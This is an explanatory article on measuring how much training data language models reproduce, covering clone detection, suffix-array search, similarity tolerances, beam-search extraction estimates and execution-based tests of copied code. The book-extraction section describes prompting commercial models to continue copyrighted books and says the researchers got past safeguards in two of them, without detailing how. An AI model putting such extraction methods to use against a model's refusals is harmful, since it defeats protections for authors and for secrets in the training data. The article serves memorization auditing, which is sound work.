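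In their study of CodeParrot, Yang and colleagues searched 20,000 outputs with Simian, an ordinary clone detector. They chose it partly because it accepts incomplete code, which language models often produce and some other detectors cannot process.

The researchers merged the 50 gigabytes of training data into one file, split it into 53 chunks and searched them in parallel, which took about an hour on a 48-core machine. They did not attempt this with StarCoder, whose training data was about 60 times larger.

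Besides the 381 copied fragments from unprompted outputs, Yang and colleagues sorted 381 from a second set of outputs, for which they had given CodeParrot the first line of a function as a prompt. A fragment could belong to more than one category:

| Content of the copied fragments | No prompt | First line of a function |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or copyright notice | 216 | 222 |
| Import statements | 129 | 112 |
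| Method calls | 25 | 60 |
| Exception handling | 9 | 32 |
| Any program code | 239 | 304 |

The prompted outputs better reflect how programmers use a code model, and more of their copied fragments contained working code. In the unprompted set, at least 82 of the 381 fragments contained only documentation, probably mostly licence notices. A detector that strips comments would have missed most of these.

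The researchers also scanned the unprompted outputs for secrets with a separate tool and found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that occur in the training data.

The study's count of 40,125 distinct fragments is hard to interpret without the sample size. The researchers found 14,645 fragments in 5,000 outputs of the same length and more than 8 million in 10 million outputs. The share of outputs containing a copy is easier to compare between models. It was about 57 percent for CodeParrot and about 43 percent for a version with less than a tenth as many parameters.

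Exact matching also misses slightly altered copies. One StarCoder output was identical to a file on GitHub except for an email address. The model's developers had replaced the email addresses in its training data, and the researchers believe that the model had memorized the altered file. A Type 1 clone match between the output and the original file would end at that line.

### Suffix arrays

To search trillions of tokens for exact copies of any length, researchers use a suffix array. A suffix of a text is everything from a given position to the end. The array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", counting positions from zero, it looks like this:

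| Position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 5 | a |
| 3 | ana |
| 1 | anana |
| 0 | banana |
| 4 | na |
| 2 | nana |

Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other in the list. To find "ana", a program looks at the middle entry, decides which half the string must be in, and repeats this on that half until it reaches the block of suffixes that begin with "ana". The block has two entries, so the string occurs twice, at positions 3 and 1. Each step halves the part left to search, so even 5 trillion entries take only about 42 steps.

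*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses suffix arrays to index public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list, so a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 10 terabytes. Even with the whole index on disk, the program counts the occurrences of a passage in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

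The main drawback of a standard suffix array index is the disk space it needs. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text with an FM-index, a compressed structure that takes up 7 percent of the space.

An auditor usually does not know which part of an output is a copy. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built on infini-gram, finds the longest match starting at each position of an output with just one search per position. Suppose the output contains "anab" and the corpus is "banana". The corpus does not contain "anab", but in the sorted list of its suffixes, "anab" would fall between "ana" and "anana". The longest match is always the start of one of these two neighbours, here "ana". OLMoTrace searches all positions in parallel and then drops every match that lies inside a longer one. In a test on 98 conversations, it traced responses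 averaging 458 tokens through 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, taking about 4.5 seconds per response.

OLMoTrace is meant to show users where a response may have come from, and some of its rules make it a poor tool for measuring copied code. A match cannot continue past a line break, so a five-line function copied word for word shows up as five short matches at best. A full stop also ends a match, which can split a call such as `values.sort()`. And OLMoTrace keeps only the matches with the rarest combinations of words, about 23 for a 450-token response. An auditor who wants to count long copies should search the suffix array without these rules.

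### What one renamed variable does

Suppose a model reproduces `mean_positive` exactly but renames the variable `kept` to `wins`. The function has 35 programming-language tokens, and four of them are `kept`. An exact search now finds runs of 6, 14, 6, 4 and 1 tokens instead of one run of 35. Together these runs are still evidence of a common source, but each looks ordinary by itself. A fragment such as `) / len (`, for example, occurs in countless files.

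Fingerprints work better because the score depends on how many of them two files share, whether or not they are consecutive. Without spaces, `mean_positive` has 92 characters and therefore 88 5-grams. Renaming `kept` to `wins` changes 29 of these and leaves 59 unchanged. Winnowing keeps only some of the 5-grams as fingerprints, but many of these will still match, and together they point to the same file.

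This advantage depends on a short k. With k = 50, every k-gram in the function would contain `kept`, so the renamed copy would share no fingerprint with the original.

Suffix arrays can also find renamed copies if the auditor replaces all names with placeholders in both the corpus and the output before building the index. The renamed function then matches as a single run of 35 tokens again. This requires a second large index and produces more accidental matches with code that has the same structure.

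For prose, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) developed a newer method, *SoftMatcha 2*, that searches more than a trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for passages in which some words have been replaced, added or removed. They report that it finds benchmark questions in training data that exact searches miss.

### Vector search followed by fingerprints

Fingerprints tolerate renaming, but looking them up takes longer as the corpus grows. When Gurioli and colleagues timed a MOSS-style search, the time per query rose almost in proportion to the number of code snippets. Their system, HybridSourceTracker, avoids this by using fingerprints only in its last step.

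A small language model converts every snippet in the corpus into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained this model to give a 60-token fragment a vector close to that of the full snippet it came from, and renamed words in half of the training fragments. To trace a piece of code (the query), the system computes its vector and retrieves the 100 snippets with the closest vectors. The database links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the query's vector, so it examines only a small part of the corpus. The system then ranks the 100 candidates by the Jaccard similarity between their Winnowing fingerprints and the query's.

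The researchers tested the system on a collection of 100,000 snippets. They cut fragments from the snippets, renamed some of the words in half of the trials, and checked how high the true source ranked in the results. A fragment scores 1 if its source comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is missing. The table shows the average score over all fragments, called the mean reciprocal rank, as a percentage. The researchers tested OLMoTrace only on fragments that had gone through the renaming procedure.

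| Fragment length in tokens | Vector search alone | Winnowing | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace, renamed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 480 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

None of the methods can reliably trace a fragment of seven tokens, or about a line and a half of code. HybridSourceTracker does worse than Winnowing at that length because its vector search often leaves the true source out of the 100 candidates, and the fingerprinting step cannot recover it. The two methods perform equally well at 30 tokens, or about four lines. At 60 tokens, HybridSourceTracker is ahead by about five percentage points, and the gap then narrows again. HybridSourceTracker's main advantage over Winnowing is therefore speed, with a modest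 gain in accuracy for longer fragments.

Part of that gain may come from how the researchers set up Winnowing. They used 16-bit hashes, which have only 65,536 possible values. If each of the 100,000 snippets has 200 fingerprints, an average value occurs in about 300 snippets, most of them unrelated. To limit the work, the search also ignores any hash that occurs in more than 0.5 percent of the snippets, here 500. Schleimer and colleagues used 64-bit hashes for their web pages to avoid such collisions. Longer hashes might help both methods, but Winnowing alone has to search the whole collection with them, so it probably has more to gain.

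The comparison with OLMoTrace is not quite fair, since the other methods received unaltered fragments half the time, but this explains little of the 45-point gap at 60 tokens. In a separate test, raising the chance of replacing each eligible word from 10 to 60 percent lowered HybridSourceTracker's average score only from 72.6 to 68.6 percent.

Renaming may not explain the whole gap, though Gurioli and colleagues suggest it does. Their procedure replaces only words that have more than three letters and occur at least three times in the fragment, and it replaces each of these with a probability of 20 percent. In `mean_positive`, the only such word is `kept`, so the function would stay unchanged four times out of five. OLMoTrace's other rules, such as the one about line breaks, may also have lowered its score. Testing OLMoTrace on unaltered code would separate the two effects, but the researchers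 report no such result.

Because the renaming was light, the test also provides little evidence about copies like `average_gain`, in which every name is new. For such copies, it is still safer to replace all the names with placeholders before the search.

The researchers measured HybridSourceTracker's accuracy only on collections of up to 100,000 snippets. Training sets for code models contain billions, and the researchers estimated only the search time for collections of that size. The test collections always contained each fragment's true source, so the results give no false-positive rate. The system returns a ranked list even when no true source exists. When it ranked a wrong snippet first for a 60-token fragment, a language model rated the similarity between the two 2.2 on average on a scale of 1 to 5. An auditor would need to set a minimum score for the top result to count as a match.

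Gurioli and colleagues state that their system does not measure memorization, and that finding a similar snippet does not establish that the model memorized it. The OLMoTrace paper likewise warns against treating the documents the tool finds as the cause of an output. The HybridSourceTracker test illustrates why, since the system traced most of the longer fragments to their sources even though the researchers had cut every fragment from existing files and no language model had generated any of them.

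## Measuring copies that differ by small edits

After a search finds a likely source, the auditor has to decide whether the output is close enough to count as a copy. Requiring an exact match is too strict. A prefix attack usually compares the model's next 50 tokens with those in the training document, and under an exact test, an output with 49 matching tokens still counts as a miss. To count near copies, the auditor needs a similarity measure and a tolerance, and both affect the result.

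### Four measures on one line of code

Here is the second line of `mean_positive`, followed by a copy in which one name has changed:

```python
kept = [v for v in values if v > 0]
kept = [v for v in trades if v > 0]
```

Each line has 13 tokens, and only the eighth differs.

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here it is 1. A program calculates it by filling in a table, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i tokens of one text and the first j tokens of the other:

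D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. In the third, c is 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. The table starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and its last cell holds the Levenshtein distance. Allowing insertions matters because a model may add one token at the start of a passage. Comparing the texts position by position would then show a mismatch at almost every token, although the Levenshtein distance is 1.

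Normalized edit similarity adjusts for length by dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Here that gives 1 − 1/13, or 0.92. Auditors can also measure edits and length in characters. Changing `values` to `trades` takes four character edits in a 35-character line, which gives a similarity of 0.89.

BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation, counts shared runs of one to four tokens:

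| Length of run | Runs in the copy | Also in the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |

The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the source. No penalty applies here, so BLEU = (12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 6/10)^(1/4), or 0.76. A single changed token lowers BLEU much more than it lowers edit similarity because it breaks every run that contains it.

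The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that both texts contain. In this pair it is the seven tokens before the changed name, or 54 percent of the line.

### Where the measures disagree

The same number of edits can produce very different scores. Take a 50-token passage in which no token occurs twice, and change it in three ways:

| Change | Levenshtein distance | Edit similarity | BLEU | Longest common substring |
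|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the last five tokens | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 45 tokens |
| Replace tokens 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 9 tokens |
| Swap the two halves | 50 | 0 | 0.97 | 25 tokens |

Edit distance is the same for the first two changes, although the first leaves a long exact copy and the second leaves only fragments. Edit similarity and BLEU disagree most when the halves are swapped. All 50 tokens remain, but edit similarity is zero because moving 25 tokens takes 25 deletions and 25 insertions. BLEU is almost 1 because only the few runs that crossed the middle are lost. Edit distance over a whole file is therefore a poor choice for code, where a model can easily write two functions in a different order.

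Edit distance also counts a renamed variable every time it occurs. Renaming `kept` to `wins` throughout `mean_positive` takes four edits in 35 tokens, or 11 percent, so a tolerance of 10 percent would miss a copy that differs only in one variable's name. Replacing names with placeholders before the comparison avoids this.

### The usual tolerances

The BLEU threshold of 0.75 comes from *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, in which Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested what happens when a model cannot produce exact copies. Their filter, MemFree, checks each token before the model outputs it and makes the model choose another if the token would complete a sequence of a set length from the training data. The filter for an 800-gigabyte training set took up just 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it stored only ten-token sequences that occur more than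 once.

The filter blocked exact copies, but the models still produced near copies with misspelled words, changed punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and". A company that blocks exact matches and then audits its model with an exact search would therefore find nothing, even if readers could easily recognize the source.

Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as a near copy if its BLEU score was above 0.75, a threshold they chose after looking at examples. In a standard extraction test without the filter, up to twice as many outputs passed this threshold as matched the training data exactly. They warn that the threshold may both overcount and undercount near copies, and that a human judge might not see every match as a copy.

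*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also uses the same number for a small model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and finds about three times as many memorized sequences as exact matching does. The rate was 7.2 percent on The Stack, a collection of code, and 1.9 percent on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

The share of changed tokens that a BLEU threshold of 0.75 allows depends on passage length. In a 50-token passage, four isolated substitutions give a score of 0.79 and five give 0.73, so the threshold allows four, or 8% of the tokens. In a 20-token passage, one gives 0.86 and two give 0.71, so it allows only one, or 5%. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the threshold to 20-token continuations, which makes it a stricter test than it would be for 50-token ones.

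The other common tolerance, five token edits in a 50-token passage, is easier to interpret. Google uses a similar one in its model reports. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes prefix attacks with 50-token continuations on training data from many sources. It calls a passage exactly memorized if every token matches, and approximately memorized if the edit distance is at most 10 percent.

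Gemma 3 reproduced far less text than earlier Google models, but approximate memorization was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization on average. An audit of Gemma 3 that counted only exact matches would therefore miss most of the copying. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports lower ratios of approximate to exact memorization for two earlier models, 1.5 for Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5. The ratio can rise simply because exact copies become rarer, so a high ratio does not mean that a model copies a lot. The trend may have arisen because Google's measures against copying remove exact copies more effectively than near ones, as MemFree did, but the reports do not test this.

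Google also ran this test on a model it had trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the test detected no memorization. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorization rate. It says only that the developers filtered the training data, partly to reduce "the risk of recitation".

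### Measuring how much of a book a model reproduces

Tolerances for 50-token passages do not work for an 80,000-word output. A model may reproduce a chapter, drift into its own version of the story and then return to the original text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a block-matching method for such outputs that calculates the share of a book that appears in long, nearly exact passages.

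The method first removes superficial differences, such as capital letters and the style of quotation marks, and splits both texts into words. It then has six steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that both texts share, then do the same for the text before it and the text after it, until no shared runs remain. This gives a list of exact blocks in the order of the book.
2. Merge neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in both texts and the two gaps differ by at most one word.
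3. Discard every block of fewer than 20 words.
4. Merge again, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three.
5. Discard every block of fewer than 100 words.
6. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divide by the length of the book. The result is the near-verbatim recall.

Suppose the first step finds four blocks of 40, 15, 12 and 50 words, separated by gaps of one, eight and two words in both texts. The first merge joins the first two blocks into one of 55 words and the last two into one of 62, and both pass the first filter. The second merge closes the eight-word gap, and the resulting block counts in full as 117 words, which excludes the 11 words in the gaps.

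If the last gap were three words long instead of two, the 12-word block would stay on its own, and the first filter would remove it. That would leave blocks of 55 and 50 words with a gap of 23 words between them, too wide for the second merge. Both blocks are shorter than 100 words, so the count would fall from 117 to zero. The researchers accept such losses because they want every passage they count to be strong evidence of copying. The method can also miss passages that the model reproduces in a different order from the book.

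In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. The table shows the share of each book that they recovered in one run, calculated from the published word counts:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not run |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
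| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0 | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | <0.1% |
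| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | not run |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | <0.1% | 0 | not run |

For the first Harry Potter book, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its word counts imply: 95.8, 76.8, 70.3 and 4.0 percent.

The table can't be used to rank the models because the researchers used different settings for each one and had to overcome safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They also chose mostly books that, according to an earlier study, another model had highly memorized, so the results are weak evidence about books in general. Even so, recall was below 10 percent in 34 of the 45 runs.

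A low recall can still mean a lot of copied text. Grok 3's 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's recall for the first Harry Potter book is 3.9 percent because it refused to continue after chapter one. However, about 74 percent of the words it wrote belong to copied passages. A more intensive procedure that started at each chapter recovered more text from GPT-4.1, so the recall from a single run is a minimum.

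The 100-word limit makes chance matches very unlikely. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* reuses the characters and events of the opening, but almost none of it counts because the wording is different. The researchers also tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could complete even its opening, so there was no long output to compare. This result supports the claim that the models had memorized the other books, but it does not test how often the block-matching method produces false positives.

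### Why one output underestimates the risk

Many extraction tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Each prompt then has only one possible output. Users normally get outputs with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a copy on one attempt and not on the next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that studies based on greedy decoding therefore miss large amounts of extraction.

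In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the 50 tokens before the passage, the model produces it exactly with a probability of 14.3 percent, and produces two versions with small edits with probabilities of 14.8 and 6.7 percent. The three versions together have a probability of about 36 percent, and there are many more like them. With greedy decoding, the model always produces a near copy instead of the exact passage, so a test for exact matches finds no extraction.

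What the auditor wants to know is the total probability of all continuations within the tolerance. For a true continuation s and a tolerance of ε edits, it is:

p(ε) = Σ P(v | prompt), over all continuations v with Levenshtein distance(v, s) ≤ ε

With ε = 0, this is the probability of the exact text, which a program can calculate in a single pass through the model. A larger tolerance allows too many continuations to check. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, two substitutions in a 50-token passage allow more than a trillion versions.

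The auditor could instead sample many outputs and count the near copies. But if near copies have a total probability of 1 percent, the auditor needs about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. Estimating a probability of 0.1 percent reliably would require around 100,000 samples for each passage.

### A lower bound from beam search

Their solution is a form of beam search, which follows the most promising continuations in parallel. They assume that the model samples each token from the 40 most likely ones, a common setting. The search works as follows:

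1. Start with the prompt and extend it with each of the 40 most likely next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 continuations with the highest probability so far.
3. Extend each of these with its own 40 most likely tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat this until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 candidates at the last step.
5. Discard the candidates that are more than five edits from the true text, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

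The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near copy. It counts no probability twice, because the search computes the exact probability of every candidate and each one is a different continuation, but it may leave out near copies that the search dropped along the way. Computing the bound takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound is 71.6 percent, five times the probability of the exact text.

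Keeping only 20 continuations works because few next tokens are likely when a model reproduces memorized text. The researchers count a passage as extractable if its total probability is at least 0.001. For a single 50-token continuation to reach that probability, its tokens need an average probability of about 0.87 (the 50th root of 0.001), and at most nine of them can differ from the model's most likely token. Such a continuation usually ranks near the top of the list at every step. The method works less well if the probability is spread over many unlikely versions. In one test on a passage with a total probability of about 1 percent, the bound was 89 percent of the value the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

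A variant of the search also drops any candidate that can no longer end up within five edits of the true text. This leaves more room for useful candidates and lets the search stop early if no candidates remain.

The researchers applied the method to OLMo 2 32B and passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The table shows the share of passages that count as extracted:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
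|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits raises the rate by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points in both rows. Using the total probability instead of one output adds 0.8 to 1.0 points. An auditor who does neither finds less than a quarter of the passages found by doing both. The lower row uses a looser definition, since a probability of 0.001 means one copy in a thousand attempts. The 2.57 percent is therefore the share of passages that the model can reproduce, not the share of its outputs that are copies.

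The difference was larger for Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*. Of 4,324 extractable passages, 1,606 fell below the threshold when only the exact text counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most likely choices. Many of the edits were trivial. One passage had a near-verbatim probability of 78 percent, and its versions differed in having "money— that" or "money—that". The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book. If so, the result of the exact test depends partly on whether the auditor has the right edition.

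The number of passages found only by the near-verbatim test also grew with model size, from 76 for Llama 2 7B to 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. Exact matching may therefore miss more copying in the larger models that most people use.

### What a looser tolerance lets in

A looser tolerance also admits more text that resembles the source by chance. But OLMo 2's extraction rate on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after its training cutoff stayed close to zero at every tolerance up to five edits, so most of the additional matches in the training data were probably real copies.

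Five edits would be far too many for a short piece of code. Suppose a programmer who has never seen `mean_positive` writes this line:

```python
rows = [r for r in table if r > 0]
```

Another line that filters a list is five token edits away from the line in `mean_positive`. Five edits are 10 percent of a 50-token passage but 38 percent of a 13-token line. The tokens the two lines share are just the normal way to filter a list in Python. A tolerance of five edits would find every copy of the line with renamed variables, but also thousands of lines that programmers wrote independently.

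Model-generated code tends to overlap with the training text more than prose does, even in longer passages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, compares the model's continuations with the training text by edit distance and by ChrF++, a score for shared words and characters. The developers attribute the greater overlap for code to programming languages being more constrained than natural language, which makes code more predictable and repetitive. A tolerance that works for novels may therefore flag too much code.

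Unrelated texts score above zero on similarity measures. *Apertus* (2025) measures copying by the open Apertus models with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Common words such as "the" and "of" are enough to produce some overlap. The models scored about 0.18, which is roughly what unrelated books score, and the developers found no copying. The score does not mean that 18 percent of the text was copied.

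An auditor can offset a looser tolerance with a longer minimum length, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they allowed gaps of ten words but required blocks of at least 100. The right combination depends on the material, so the auditor should check it against text the model was not trained on. But the auditor will not find the version of `mean_positive` with a loop at any reasonable tolerance. It behaves like the original, but the longest run of tokens the two share is the six in the first line.

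## Detecting semantic clones, which share behaviour but not text

To find copies like the loop version of `mean_positive`, an auditor has to compare what the code does. No program can do that for every pair of functions, so every method is an approximation.

### Why equivalence is undecidable

Take any program P that needs no input and prints nothing, and write two functions:

```python
def first():
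    run(P)
    return 0

def second():
    return 0
```

Suppose one function returns 0, and another runs a program P and then returns 0. The two functions behave alike only if P eventually stops. A program that could always tell whether two functions are equivalent could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about a program's behaviour. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) point out in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* that the usual definitions of a Type 4 clone are thus undecidable in general.

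An auditor can prove that some pairs of functions are equivalent. Showing that two functions differ is easier, since one input that gives different outputs is enough. But matching outputs don't prove equivalence unless the tests cover every possible input.

### Comparing syntax trees and data flow

CodeBLEU extends BLEU with two measures of a program's structure. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, designed it to score generated code against a reference solution, not to detect copying. With equal weights, the formula is:

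CodeBLEU = 0.25 × BLEU + 0.25 × weighted BLEU + 0.25 × tree match + 0.25 × data-flow match

Weighted BLEU compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens.

CodeBLEU's tree match compares syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of programs. For `sum(kept) / len(kept)`, the tree has a division at the top, two function calls below it and the names at the bottom. CodeBLEU removes the bottom level and calculates what share of the original's subtrees also occur in the output.

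CodeBLEU's data-flow match records which variables each value comes from. In `total = total + v`, the new value of `total` comes from its old value and `v`. CodeBLEU replaces the variable names with neutral ones and calculates the share of these links that the output reproduces.

In an example by Ren and colleagues, a function that should return an average returns the wrong variable. BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the tree match is 100, so only the data flow reveals the error. In another example, only a variable's name changes. BLEU falls to about 76, but the tree and data-flow matches stay at 100, which brings CodeBLEU to 88.

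CodeBLEU therefore handles renaming well but not restructuring. The loop version of `mean_positive` has a different tree from the original and uses two variables, `total` and `count`, that the original lacks. The data-flow match also ignores the operation, so it treats `x = a + b` and `x = a - b` as the same. Scores are comparable only if they use the same weights, and *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives a version in which the two structural measures make up 80 percent of the total.

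Tree edit distance extends Levenshtein distance to syntax trees by counting the node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. Replacing a list comprehension with an equivalent loop still takes many edits.

### Embeddings and language-model judges

An embedding model converts each function into a vector, as in the first step of HybridSourceTracker. The similarity of two functions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Functions on the same topic tend to have similar vectors even if their syntax differs.

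Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested an embedding on six datasets, built mostly from solutions to programming problems, and measured AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00. The non-clones in such datasets are usually solutions to different problems, so topic alone may be enough to tell them from clones. In an audit, the model is given the name of the function to write, so even a wrong answer is about the right topic.

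In an example from Meeus and colleagues, embedding similarity barely distinguished a working version of a Rust function from a failed one. The original function, from the training data, extracts password characters from MD5 hashes. One model's attempt did not match the original's output on any test input, yet four embedding models gave it similarities of 0.87 to 0.95. A working version scored 0.88 to 0.97.

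The auditor can also give both functions to a language model and ask it to rate from 0 to 1 how similar their logic is. The model can recognize that a loop and a list comprehension calculate the same average. However, it predicts what the code would do rather than running it, and it can miss a small difference that changes the output.

### Running both functions on the same inputs

Running the code avoids this guesswork. Meeus and colleagues define the functional similarity between a training function x and a generated function x* as the share of N inputs on which they produce the same result:

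SIM(x, x*) = (1/N) × Σ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x*, Iₖ)]

Here Iₖ is the k-th input, Exec is the result of running a function on it, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to `mean_positive`, the version with a loop, and the renamed clone that has 100 in place of 0:

| Input | Original | Loop version | Renamed clone |
|---|---|---|---|
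| `[]` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `[-5, 0]` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `[4, 8]` | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| `[-3, 150]` | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| `[50, 150]` | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Similarity to the original | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The renamed clone's text is much closer to the original, but its behaviour is less similar. The result also depends on which inputs are tested, since all three functions would appear equivalent on the first two alone.

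Most real functions are harder to run than `mean_positive` because they read files, call websites or change objects elsewhere in the program. Meeus and colleagues therefore count files and settings as part of the input. The result includes the returned value, error messages, printed text, changes to objects and calls to outside services. Two results are equal only if all of these match, apart from tiny rounding differences.

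Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets up the tests for each function using Opus 4.7. It installs missing packages, writes stand-ins for outside services and designs ten inputs, using only the original function and its source file. A test counts as conclusive if at least eight inputs run without error on the original, together execute at least 80 percent of its lines, and produce at least two different results. The researchers treat two functions as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8.

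The agent reached a conclusive result for 90 percent of 5,000 Python functions. Without an agent, the researchers could test only 2 percent of the functions in isolation. The share rose to 13 percent when Opus 4.7 supplied the missing imports and definitions and had one chance to correct them.

The agent takes about two minutes for a Python function and up to five for one in Rust. At that rate, 5,000 Python functions take roughly 200 hours of agent time, although the researchers ran up to 30 agents in parallel. The scores also depend on which agent is used. Scores from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had a correlation of 0.79, so the two would probably disagree about some functions near the threshold.

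### The reference model as a control

Equivalent behaviour does not prove memorization, since any competent code model can write `mean_positive` from its name. Meeus and colleagues therefore count a training function as functionally memorized only if it meets three conditions:

1. The audited model's version behaves like the training function, with a functional similarity of at least 0.8.
2. The two texts differ, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
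3. A reference model with the same prompt does not produce an equivalent function, so its functional similarity is below 0.8.

Training a separate reference model for each function, with that function removed from the training data, would take far too much compute, so the researchers used earlier versions of the audited models as references. For OLMo 3, they compared the model before and after midtraining, a later stage of training on selected data. They tested the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions on Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. They also tested StarCoder and CrystalCoder on Python.

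The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines and had a small language model pick out those that seemed to reveal how a real product or service works, such as pricing rules, so the sample was not random. Only 7 to 10 percent passed. The final sets had 5,000 functions per language, except for Rust (2,612) and Go (3,735). Each model being tested received the function's name and parameters, plus up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and wrote one version with greedy decoding.

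### An example with commission rates

One of the training functions calculates sales commissions in three Bulgarian cities. In Varna, the rate is 4.5 percent on sales of up to 500, 7.5 percent up to 1,000, 10 percent up to 10,000 and 13 percent above that. The prompt contained only the function's name, `calculate_commission_rate`, and its two parameters, `city` and `sales_volume`, with their types.

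After midtraining, OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with the same three cities and the same rates for Varna, but organized it differently. Reduced to Varna, the two versions work like this:

```python
def original(sales):
    steps = [(500, 0.045), (1000, 0.075), (10000, 0.1), (inf, 0.13)]
    for limit, rate in steps:
        if sales <= limit:
            return rate

def generated(sales):
    rates = (0.045, 0.075, 0.1, 0.13)
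    if sales <= 500:
        return rates[0]
    elif sales <= 1000:
        return rates[1]
    elif sales <= 10000:
        return rates[2]
    else:
        return rates[3]
```

Before midtraining, the model invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. The table shows how similar each measure rates the two outputs to the training function:

| Measure | After midtraining | Before midtraining |
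|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| CodeBLEU's tree match alone | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Tree edit similarity | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Embeddings (four models) | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Judge (three prompts) | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Execution | 0.80 | 0.00 |

An audit based on BLEU would miss this copy, and the tree match ranks the invented American rates above the copy. The embeddings and the judge both separate the two outputs clearly.

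The model's knowledge of the rates in Varna is strong evidence of memorization, because better coding skills cannot explain it. But it does not identify the source. The researchers found at least three other functions in the training data with very similar logic, and the model may have learned the rates from any of them.

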